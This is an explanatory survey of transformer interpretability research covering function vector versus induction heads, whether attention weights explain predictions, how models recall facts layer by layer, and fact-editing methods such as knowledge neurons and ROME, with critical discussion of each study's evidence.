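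The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped little in the others. But heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score fairly highly on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

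This seems to contradict *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which presented induction heads as the main source of in-context learning. But that paper used a different measure, the difference in the model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. The 2022 paper also notes a problem with the measure, which is that removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning, because damaging the model's ordinary predictions left more room for context to improve them.

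The distinction is also useful for studying heads that fetch information from far back in a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measured how much damage removing heads caused at each position in a 4,096-token context. The damage soon levelled off for function vector heads but kept growing with position for induction heads. The study compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that applies the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

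Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw them emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might help models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

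Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, discouraged copying during training by leaving a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the context. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model had only one head with an induction score above 80%, while the normally trained model had 12. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences fell by 66%.

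Its few-shot learning held up much better. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers removed examples that shared the correct answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, so some of the normal model's success had come from copying answers. Function vector heads still formed, so they do not need the usual sudden appearance of many induction heads. However, the method did not remove induction completely. The main comparison also uses one training run per method, and the models do poorly on many of the tasks.

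Both of a head's circuits could shape a function vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that the vector for a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples. In Gemma-2-2B, this sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation on average. The heads gave more weight to examples that identified the task unambiguously. For instance, "Paris: Paris" could mean either "repeat the word" or "capitalise it", while "paris: Paris" rules out the first.

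This preference became stronger when examples could draw on earlier ones through attention. To find out how that helped, the researchers combined the queries and keys from a normal run with the values from a run that blocked attention between examples, and then did the reverse. The improvement came more consistently through queries and keys, which determine how much each example counts, than through values.

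### Do attention weights explain predictions?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against the common practice of treating the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for a prediction. They studied text classifiers that used attention on top of recurrent networks, an older design. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction.

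Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the alternative weights did not come from a trained model, since Jain and Wallace had changed them for one input at a time and left the rest of the network alone. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. On some of the datasets, equal weights for every word worked nearly as well as learned ones, so those datasets were a poor test of what attention explains.

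The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. If it must identify what caused the output, attention weights are incomplete even for a single head, because the OV circuit also matters. The vector that a head adds from position j is

α_j x_j W_V W_O

Suppose a head at "of" gives the first token in the prompt a weight of 0.9 and "Needle" a weight of 0.1. If the vectors x_j W_V W_O have lengths of 0.1 and 5, the head adds a vector of length 0.09 from the first token and one of length 0.5 from "Needle". "Needle" therefore contributes more than five times as much as the first token, with one-ninth of the weight. This happens in practice because the weights must sum to 1 even when no position is relevant. Elhage and colleagues found that heads often give most of their attention to a default position with a small value vector, and they recommend multiplying each weight by the length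 of the value vector.

A vector's length doesn't determine its effect on a particular token either, because a long vector may leave that token's logit unchanged or lower it. Name movers and negative name movers both attend strongly to "Mary", but negative name movers lower its logit while name movers raise it.

Interactions between heads also make attention weights harder to interpret. An induction head's weights show that it copied "lamp", but not that an earlier head made the match possible. In the indirect object task, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass on the position of the first. Elhage and colleagues consider attention patterns straightforward to interpret in a one-layer model without FFNs, provided one also knows what the heads write. In deeper models, earlier heads can change a later head's queries, keys and values, which the attention pattern alone doesn't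 reveal.

### Attention fixed at random

Another way to test the importance of attention patterns is to stop the model from learning them. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, June 2025) compares a standard transformer with three restricted versions. The first keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values. The second, called MixiT, replaces the attention weights with fixed random numbers that don't depend on the text. The third keeps the FFNs at their random starting values.

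The first two both involve random attention, but MixiT mixes positions the same way for every text. With frozen query and key matrices, the scores still depend on the text, and the model can learn embeddings and other weights that make the random matrices useful.

| Task | Standard | Frozen queries and keys | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value by its key | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Repeated induction | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
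| Ten-digit addition | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Log perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

Repeated induction chains several lookups. In "a d c a d a", "d" follows the previous "a", and "c" follows the earlier "d", so two lookups lead from the final "a" to "c".

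MixiT fails when the relevant position changes from one text to the next. It succeeds at addition, where each digit always has the same place, and at judging reviews, where a rough mixture of all the words may be enough. It is much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity on Wikipedia about 2.6 times the standard model's (converted from the log scale). A model with frozen queries and keys has a perplexity only about a third higher than the standard model's, and it still forms induction heads.

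These results show that some tasks don't require selecting which positions to draw information from. They don't show that a model can do without attention, because MixiT still moves information between positions.

Dong and colleagues also had the models memorise about 262,000 random pairs of keys and values. In a test with small models, the standard model learned all the pairs, the model with frozen queries and keys 69%, MixiT 67%, and the model with frozen FFNs 19%. Freezing the FFNs halved the number of trainable parameters, but the model also stored less per trainable parameter, at 1.13 bits compared with 2.98 for the standard model. Freezing the queries and keys removed only about 8% of the trainable parameters, yet the model failed to learn 31% of the pairs. FFNs did most of the storing in this experiment, but they stored more when the model could also learn where to attend.

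## How a model recalls a fact, step by step

To continue "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a model has to link the building to its city and move the result to the last position. Only attention can move information between positions, but either an attention head or a feed-forward layer could supply the link. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the link in GPT-2 XL.

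Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. At the last subject token, restoring clean FFN outputs recovered at most 6.6 of these points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The strong effect at the subject, several tokens earlier and in the middle layers, was a new discovery.

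An experiment confirmed the role of FFNs by keeping their outputs at the last subject token corrupted. Restored vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. A vector from a low layer therefore helps only if the FFNs above it can process it, and by the higher layers most of that processing is done. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

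Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer FFN takes in a vector representing the subject and adds properties that the model has memorised, and that attention in later layers then copies the accumulated properties to the last position. They also conjectured that any middle-layer FFN could store any fact.

The tracing results support only part of this proposal. They show that the prediction depends on FFNs at the subject, but not that those FFNs write the city. The FFNs might only combine "Space" and "Needle" into a vector for the building, which a later component uses to look up the city. The size of the effect also depends on the method, since Zhang and Nanda found a much lower peak when they swapped subjects instead of adding noise.

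### From subject to attribute in three steps

In their 2023 study of recall, Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's vector contains and when the last position draws on it. From experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they concluded that recall has three steps, which for the Space Needle prompt would be as follows:

1. In the early layers, FFNs at "Needle" add many attributes of the building to the residual stream.
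2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is in the city of", to the last position.
3. In later layers, heads at the last position attend to "Needle" and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

The evidence for this order comes from attention knockout. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject tokens in a window of middle-to-upper layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation still reached the last position before information about the subject in prompts with a different word order.

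"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" reads the subject's vector through the unembedding to see what it contains. For Iron Man, the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To measure this over many subjects, the paper collects Wikipedia paragraphs about each one, removes common words, and calculates the share of the vector's top 50 tokens that appear among the remaining words, called the attributes rate. At the last subject token, this rate rises through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's token embeddings scores only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so the layers must add most of the attributes.

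They then set the outputs of either the FFNs or the attention layers to zero at the last subject token, for ten layers in a row. Removing early FFNs lowered the attributes rate in layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. This supports the claim that FFNs add knowledge about the subject more directly than causal tracing does. But the attributes rate counts any uncommon word that appears in the same paragraphs, so a rate of 50% does not show that a particular attribute is present. The measurement also relies on the logit lens, which is less accurate in early layers.

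### How heads extract the attribute

For the third step, Geva and colleagues looked for extraction events, in which the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position matches the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for FFNs. On average, the extracted attribute ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector, so heads do more than copy the top-ranked token.

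Extraction also depends on the earlier steps. Attention's extraction rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject tokens, and to 31.5% when it could not attend to the other tokens. Giving the attention layers an earlier version of the subject's vectors, with fewer attributes added, lowered the rate by up to half.

The test is strict. If "Seattle" ranked second in the output of each of three layers, it could easily rank first in their sum, but none of those layers would count. The 68.2% therefore does not measure attention's share of the answer.

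Some of the extracting heads seem to store facts themselves. To test this, Geva and colleagues computed a table of token pairs from each head's OV circuit:

G = Eᵀ W_V W_O E

Here E is the embedding matrix, with one column per token. For every extraction event, the researchers took the rows of G for the subject's tokens and checked whether the attribute was among the ten highest entries. They found a head with such a mapping for 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings spanned 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads held hundreds.

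This test could err in both directions. It uses the raw embedding of a token such as "Needle", but a head in layer 30 receives a vector that many layers have added to, so the test would miss a mapping that works only on the enriched vector. With ten entries per token and many heads to search, some matches will also be accidental, and a mapping in the weights may play no part in the prediction. The result makes it likely that heads store some facts, but the percentages are rough.

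### FFNs that supply the answer at the last position

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a different division of labour. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts ending in phrases such as "the capital of France is", using 15 wordings and 15 countries. With the logit lens, they saw the country's name appear at the last position in layer 9 and its capital overtake it in layer 10. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, attend to the country and write its name at the last position. According to Lv and colleagues, an FFN in a deep layer then turns the country into its capital, like a function that takes "France" as its argument and returns "Paris".

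In this account, heads carry the subject and an FFN at the end looks up the fact, though one head, L9H8, also does part of the lookup. When the researchers passed a country's bare embedding through that head's weights, some of the top tokens were capital cities.

Questions with several answers give more evidence for a lookup at the end. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct had to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. To do this, the models have to recall answers without repeating any. Yan and Jia kept only the cases where all three answers were right, which were about 70% of the countries but 10–15% of the artists and actors.

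One study measured what attention and FFNs wrote at the last position before each of three answers. In the middle layers, attention mainly promoted the subject's name and hardly promoted the answers. From the middle layers on, FFNs promoted all three answers, including those the model had already given. From layer 28, attention suppressed the earlier answers, and FFNs strengthened this suppression. The model thus promotes every answer each time, then suppresses the ones it has already given. This suppression resembles that of L10H7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small.

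Blocking the last position's attention to the subject also changed what the FFNs promoted, so they rely on information from attention. It is hard to tell what that information is. Attention might deliver only the country's identity, leaving the FFNs to look up its cities. Or it might deliver the cities in a form that the unembedding doesn't read well, which the FFNs then translate. Causal tracing on the same prompts also found a strong effect from early FFNs at the subject, as in GPT-2 XL, so an enriched subject vector is quite possible.

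The balance also varied with the question. Attention promoted the answers more clearly for cities than for songs or films. The accounts of Geva, Lv and Yan may therefore each be right about some facts in some models.

### Contributions that add up

If heads and FFNs both raise the answer's logit, the fact need not come from a single place in the model. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied this in Pythia-2.8B with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They applied direct logit attribution to the answer, "Italy", and to wrong answers that fit only the subject, such as "Rome", or only the relation, such as "Spain". They also split each head's contribution by source token.

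They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- Subject heads draw mainly on the subject and raise its attributes.
- Relation heads draw mainly on the relation and raise many possible answers to it, such as a whole range of countries.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- FFNs raise many possible answers to the relation, without favouring the right one.

A head counts as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution comes from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and as a relation head if the ratio is reversed. Heads in between are mixed.

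An invented example shows how weak contributions can give a clear answer:

| Added to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads and FFNs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With either row alone, "Italy" ties for first place, with a probability of 47% among these three tokens. With both rows, its probability rises to 79%. Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components each raise the right answer's score, their outputs differ in kind, and their sum does better than any of them alone.

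Subject heads often raise the scores of attributes that are irrelevant to the question, because their outputs don't depend on what is being asked. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head still raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads, in turn, seem to work without information about the subject. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects, performance did not fall on average.

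In Chughtai and colleagues' study, FFNs at the last position supplied the type of answer, whereas in Yan and Jia's experiments they raised the specific answers most strongly. The two studies used different models and questions. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small, handwritten dataset and counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They note that they looked at only part of what FFNs do.

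Any comparison between two cities, such as "Seattle" and "Paris", hides the effect of relation heads and FFNs of this kind, so subject heads seem to account for nearly all of the prediction. Chughtai and colleagues criticise the indirect object study for this reason. It compared "Mary" with "John", so it did not explain how GPT-2 Small predicts that the next word should be a name.

Models can also recall facts that change over time by more than one route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines how four open-weight models handle prompts that specify a year. In one route, the year changes the vector at the last subject token, and attention heads then read the answer that was valid at that time. In the other, the last position attends directly to the year, and FFNs there use it to favor the right answer. For most prompts, the models use both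 routes, and the contributions add up. The FFNs at the last position therefore help choose between specific facts, rather than only promoting a type of answer.

To test how spread out these contributions are, Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, removed connections between components of GPT-2 Medium one by one and kept those that mattered for a given relation. Circuits with under 10% of the connections still put the right answer among the top ten tokens 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. The 73% comes from the examples used to find the circuits and is an average over 14 relations, some of which, such as the last letter of a word, are hardly facts about the world. On new examples, the circuits scored 47%, the full model 44%, and random circuits of the same size zero. On new examples about capital cities, the circuits and the full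 model both scored zero.

In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, the circuits included heads and FFNs in many layers, and the answer rose gradually in rank. In TinyLLaMA, the answer rose sharply within a few layers. Yao and colleagues suspect the difference is related to how much knowledge each model can hold, but they did not test this.

### The search for an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) looked at the enrichment step in more detail and tried to explain how the FFNs at the subject find the right attributes. It studied a very narrow task, using athletes with two-token names, such as Michael Jordan, and three sports: baseball, basketball and American football.

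The Google DeepMind team first narrowed the lookup to five FFNs, in layers 2 to 6 counting from 0. Heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the position of the surname, so the five FFNs receive roughly the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan". The team could read the sport from the FFNs' output with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. This gave them a small part of a real language model that recalls facts, and they wanted to know what its neurons compute.

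The task is difficult because the input is a sum of the representations of the first and last names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball. If a linear function gives each of them a basketball score of 1, the scores of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" must also add up to 2, so at least one of them scores 1 or more. To avoid this false match, the FFNs must respond to the combination of first and last name, which requires their nonlinearity.

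One hypothesis was that each neuron detects such combinations directly and writes everything the model knows about the athletes it responds to. A neuron would serve several athletes, and the errors would average out over many neurons. This hypothesis makes three predictions, and all of them failed:

- The five layers should work in parallel. But cutting the connections between them, especially those from layer 2, clearly hurt performance.
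- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. But for nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of removing a neuron were almost uncorrelated between facts. The one exception was a moderate correlation between two facts whose answers were both years.
- The neurons that write the sport should themselves detect the combination of names.

To test the last prediction, the researchers compared a neuron's average activation for four groups of names:

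excess = both names − first name only − surname only + neither

The excess is zero if the two names contribute separately. If the neuron has an activation of 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise, the excess is 1. Measuring the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinear function showed whether the neuron had detected the combination or received it from an earlier layer. At the median, only about 23% of the total effect came from combinations that the writing neurons detected themselves.

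The results also contradicted the pure form of the other hypothesis, in which early layers scramble the sum into a nearly unique code for each full name and later layers look up the code. If that were right, the early layers would treat famous and unknown names alike and would contain no readable information about the sport. But FFN outputs were larger for known names, and a simple classifier could read the sport with increasing accuracy from layer to layer, improving markedly between layers 4 and 5. A weaker version of the hypothesis may still be true, since the outputs of most layers had lost much of the simple sum structure, and the team found this version extremely hard to refute.

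They did find one neuron with a fairly clear role, in layer 5, which was more active for baseball players. As a detector of baseball players it scored 0.893, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

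Nanda thinks the team mostly failed at its ambitious goal. Five FFNs clearly map names to sports, and the researchers could test this accurately. But even with only three possible answers, they could not identify the neurons that hold the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

### Early attention in Qwen models

Most of these studies used GPT models or close relatives. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 100 facts each, always at the last subject token. The results of their three tests did not agree for Qwen.

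The first test was causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early FFN outputs had a strong effect, as in earlier work. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention outputs also had a strong effect, most of it in one layer.

In the severing test, the researchers restored the residual vector but held the output of the most important attention or FFN layers at its corrupted value. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed.

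| Model | FFN severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on FFNs about as much as Llama does. The third test, however, again pointed to attention. Choe and colleagues set attention or FFN outputs to zero in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the top 50 tokens were still related to the subject, accepting near-synonyms as well as exact matches. Removing early attention caused a large drop in Qwen but not in GPT-2 XL or LLaMA-3.2-1B.

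They trust the zeroing test more because they think severing one attention layer has little effect when the information can take other paths, while an FFN works on one position and has no alternative path. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention.

There is reason to doubt this conclusion. Alternative paths could explain why severing attention had so little effect in Qwen, but not why severing FFNs removed 84% of the restored vector's effect. Most of that effect must pass through FFNs. Severing attention had a similarly small effect in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so this result doesn't set Qwen apart either.

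All three results would make sense if early attention prepares the input for a lookup in the FFNs. In the athlete study, heads in the first two layers copied information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Zeroing those heads would disrupt the lookup even if the FFNs stored every fact. Restoring their output would give the later FFNs a better input, and causal tracing would attribute the improvement to the heads.

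Choe and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. They built a set of 100 facts about single-token subjects, so attention didn't need to combine the parts of a name, and found the same contrast between the model families. But attention can still transform the token's own vector or add information from earlier words before the FFNs process it. They also report only the causal tracing test for these subjects. Early attention therefore seems to matter more in Qwen, but it is still unclear whether it stores facts or prepares their lookup.

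Results vary within model families, too. Early attention also had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, it had no clear effect in causal tracing, but zeroing it caused a clear drop. Differences in FFN width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size did not explain the pattern. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen or Llama models with further training, generally resembled the original models.

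### Subjects that can draw on later words

In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Needle" can't depend on "is in the city of", because those words come later. The FFNs there have to add attributes without knowing which one the prompt will ask for. (A prompt such as "The capital of France is" does give part of the relation first.)

A masked diffusion language model has no such restriction. It learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and its attention works in both directions. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to LLaDA-8B, a model of this kind. Instead of adding noise, they masked the subject, and they scaled the results so that 0 means no recovery of the answer's probability and 1 means full recovery. They restored these outputs at the subject tokens, with layers counted from 0:

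| Restored component | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| FFNs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Both | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

No single FFN recovered more than about 0.03, so the lookup involves many layers. Guo and colleagues then limited what the subject tokens could attend to in layer 0. Attention kept 84% of its effect when these tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, and 21% when they could attend only to one another. So in LLaDA, the first attention layer brings information about the relation to the subject tokens, and the early FFNs use the combination to look up the fact.

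The table alone is weak evidence that the FFNs need this combination. If both parts were strictly needed, each separate recovery would be small, but the two add up to 1.019, slightly more than the joint recovery. However, clean FFN outputs come from a run in which attention worked normally, so restoring them also restores what attention contributed to them. The same problem arose with "Nobel Peace Prize", where restoring the neuron made the head seem unnecessary. The 0.781 is therefore compatible with a lookup that depends heavily on attention.

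Later layers carry the result to the masked position. In a larger test, restoring layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.946, but only 0.019 when the researchers held layers 18 to 25 at their corrupted values. A second diffusion model, Dream-7B, showed a similar pattern.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that all the language models it tested recall facts at the same two sites, the subject's tokens in early layers and the last token in middle to late layers. LLaVA-type models attach an image encoder to such a language model. When an image shows the subject, only the late site is active in these models, although the language model inside uses both sites for text. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B use both sites for images too. The study attributes this difference to the LLaVA models' failure to use the early FFNs. If so, those FFNs still hold the facts, but the image doesn't reach them in a form that triggers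 the lookup.

### How the roles develop during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which a model's components take on their roles by comparing 40 snapshots from the first 200,000 training steps of OLMo-7B with the finished model. They traced each prediction back to the components that contributed more than a minimum amount to it. They called a component general if it often took part in predicting tokens throughout the sentence, and answer-specific if it took part only in producing the answer to a particular fact. Relation-specific components lie between the two and help produce answers for one relation, such as capitals.

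The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024:

| Heads | First snapshot | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-specific | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |

The model learned facts about places sooner than people's names. It first reached 80% accuracy on places after about 25,000 steps and on names after about 70,000.

General heads had a 95% chance of keeping their role in the next snapshot. For answer-specific heads the chance was only 48%, and 29% became inactive. The answer-specific heads in the last snapshot also overlapped little with those in the finished model, at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the last snapshot had been trained on 838 billion tokens and the finished model on more than 2.7 trillion, so that comparison covers a long period of training. Some of the turnover may also be noise. The answer-specific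 role depends on a single fact, so a head close to the minimum contribution can gain or lose the role if its contribution changes slightly.

All 32 FFNs were active throughout, and most were general. After about 35,000 to 40,000 steps, when accuracy passed 80%, many became relation-specific, but FFNs seldom kept a specialised role for long. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that FFNs may form a stable base while heads adapt. They also warn that their method favours this interpretation, because they used a much higher threshold for FFNs than for heads and treated each FFN as one unit. Since an FFN contains thousands of neurons, it can contribute to nearly every prediction even if most of its neurons are highly specialised.

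## Testing where facts are stored by editing and rerouting

A prediction can depend on a component that does not store the relevant fact. Researchers test storage more directly by changing a component's weights. If the model then says the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle, and little else changes, one might conclude that the component stored the building's location.

Even if editing a layer changes the model's answer, that layer may not have stored the original fact, because later layers receive only the sum of what earlier ones wrote. Suppose layers 5 to 10 raise the logit of "Seattle" by 4 relative to "Paris". An edit to layer 15 that adds 7 to the logit of "Paris" whenever the text mentions the Space Needle would make the model answer "Paris", even though layer 15 never held the original fact and the weights that did are unchanged. A successful edit shows that a layer can hold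 a fact about the subject. To show that it already did, one would at least have to find that the same edit works less well in other layers.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single neurons that express a fact. They used BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in blanks and attends in both directions. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored all 36,864 FFN neurons at the position of the blank. Each neuron's score is the integrated gradient of the probability of "Dublin", with zero activation as the baseline.

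Some high-scoring neurons may respond to the wording of the prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore used several wordings of each fact, nearly nine on average, and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between 2 and 5. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09.

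Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These changes are relative, so zeroing the neurons would lower a probability of 50% to about 35%. The right answer therefore keeps much of its probability without these neurons. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

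Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' FFN values and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But random neurons are a weak comparison because many would be nearly inactive on the prompt, so changing their FFN values would barely affect the output. A better comparison would use neurons that are just as active but have low scores.

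The method did much worse on GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues found that the new answer was more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases after editing, compared with 22.2% before.

### Rank-one editing

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether middle-layer FFNs store facts. ROME changes the second matrix of one FFN, W_out, which we will call W. They treat W as a memory that maps an input vector k, which they call a key, to an output vector v = kW, which they call a value. The key contains the activations of all the layer's neurons at one position, and the value is what the FFN adds to the residual stream. Both therefore cover the whole layer, unlike the FFN key and FFN value, which belong to a single neuron.

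Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Choose a key for the subject. The researcher places 50 short random texts before "Space Needle", records the neuron activations at "Needle" each time, and averages them to get k\*.
2. Find a value that gives the new answer. With the weights frozen, gradient descent searches for a vector v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the FFN's output at "Needle". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the building remains a building.
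3. Change the matrix so that it maps k\* to v\*.

For the third step, let D be the change to the matrix. The new matrix must satisfy k\*(W + D) = v\*, so

k\*D = v\* − k\*W = r

where r is the difference between the desired output and the current one. Many matrices D satisfy this equation. ROME picks the one that disturbs other texts least, which means that it minimises the sum of |kᵢD|² over keys kᵢ collected from Wikipedia. The solution is

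D = C⁻¹k\*ᵀr / (k\*C⁻¹k\*ᵀ)

where C is the sum of kᵢᵀkᵢ over the collected keys. Multiplying D by k\* gives r, as required. For any other key k, the FFN's output changes by

kD = [kC⁻¹k\*ᵀ / (k\*C⁻¹k\*ᵀ)] r

The expression in brackets is a single number that equals 1 for the Space Needle and should be close to 0 for other subjects. The edit is called rank-one because it can only add multiples of one vector, r.

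The matrix C makes the edit rely on neurons that are distinctive of the subject. In an invented layer with two neurons, the first is active on nearly every name, with an average squared activation of 9, and the second on few, with an average of 0.5. These averages are the diagonal entries of C, and the other entries are zero for simplicity. The Space Needle has the key (3, 2) and another building has (3, 0). Without C, the other building would receive 9/13 of the change, or 69%. With C, it receives 1/9, or 11%.

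On 7,500 CounterFact records, edits to GPT-2 XL gave these results:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The first two columns of results show how often the new answer was more probable than the old one, and the last shows how often the true answer remained more probable for neighbouring subjects. ROME is the only method here whose edits carry over to paraphrases without changing the answers for most neighbouring subjects. The edits also affect longer texts. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist,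 Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Human raters found that texts written after ROME edits fitted the inserted facts better than those written after constrained fine-tuning, but were somewhat less fluent.

None of the three steps requires the layer to have held the old fact. Gradient descent only optimizes a vector to make the later layers produce "Paris", so a successful edit at one layer does not show that the layer stored "Seattle". Meng and colleagues therefore compared edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and their effect on paraphrases peaked at layer 18. Causal tracing had identified the same region, and they took this agreement as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts.

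The agreement is only approximate and is between averages over many facts. *But is it really in Rome?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that ROME edits a single layer, while tracing restores ten at once.

### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

If edits work by replacing a stored fact, they should work best in the layers where tracing finds that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, the largest tracing effects lay outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. They applied ROME at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

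edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, edit success was slightly lower for facts with larger tracing effects, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In regressions, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so knowing where tracing had found a fact added almost nothing to the prediction of edit success.

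The contrast is less sharp than it looks from these numbers. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation for any measure of individual facts to explain.

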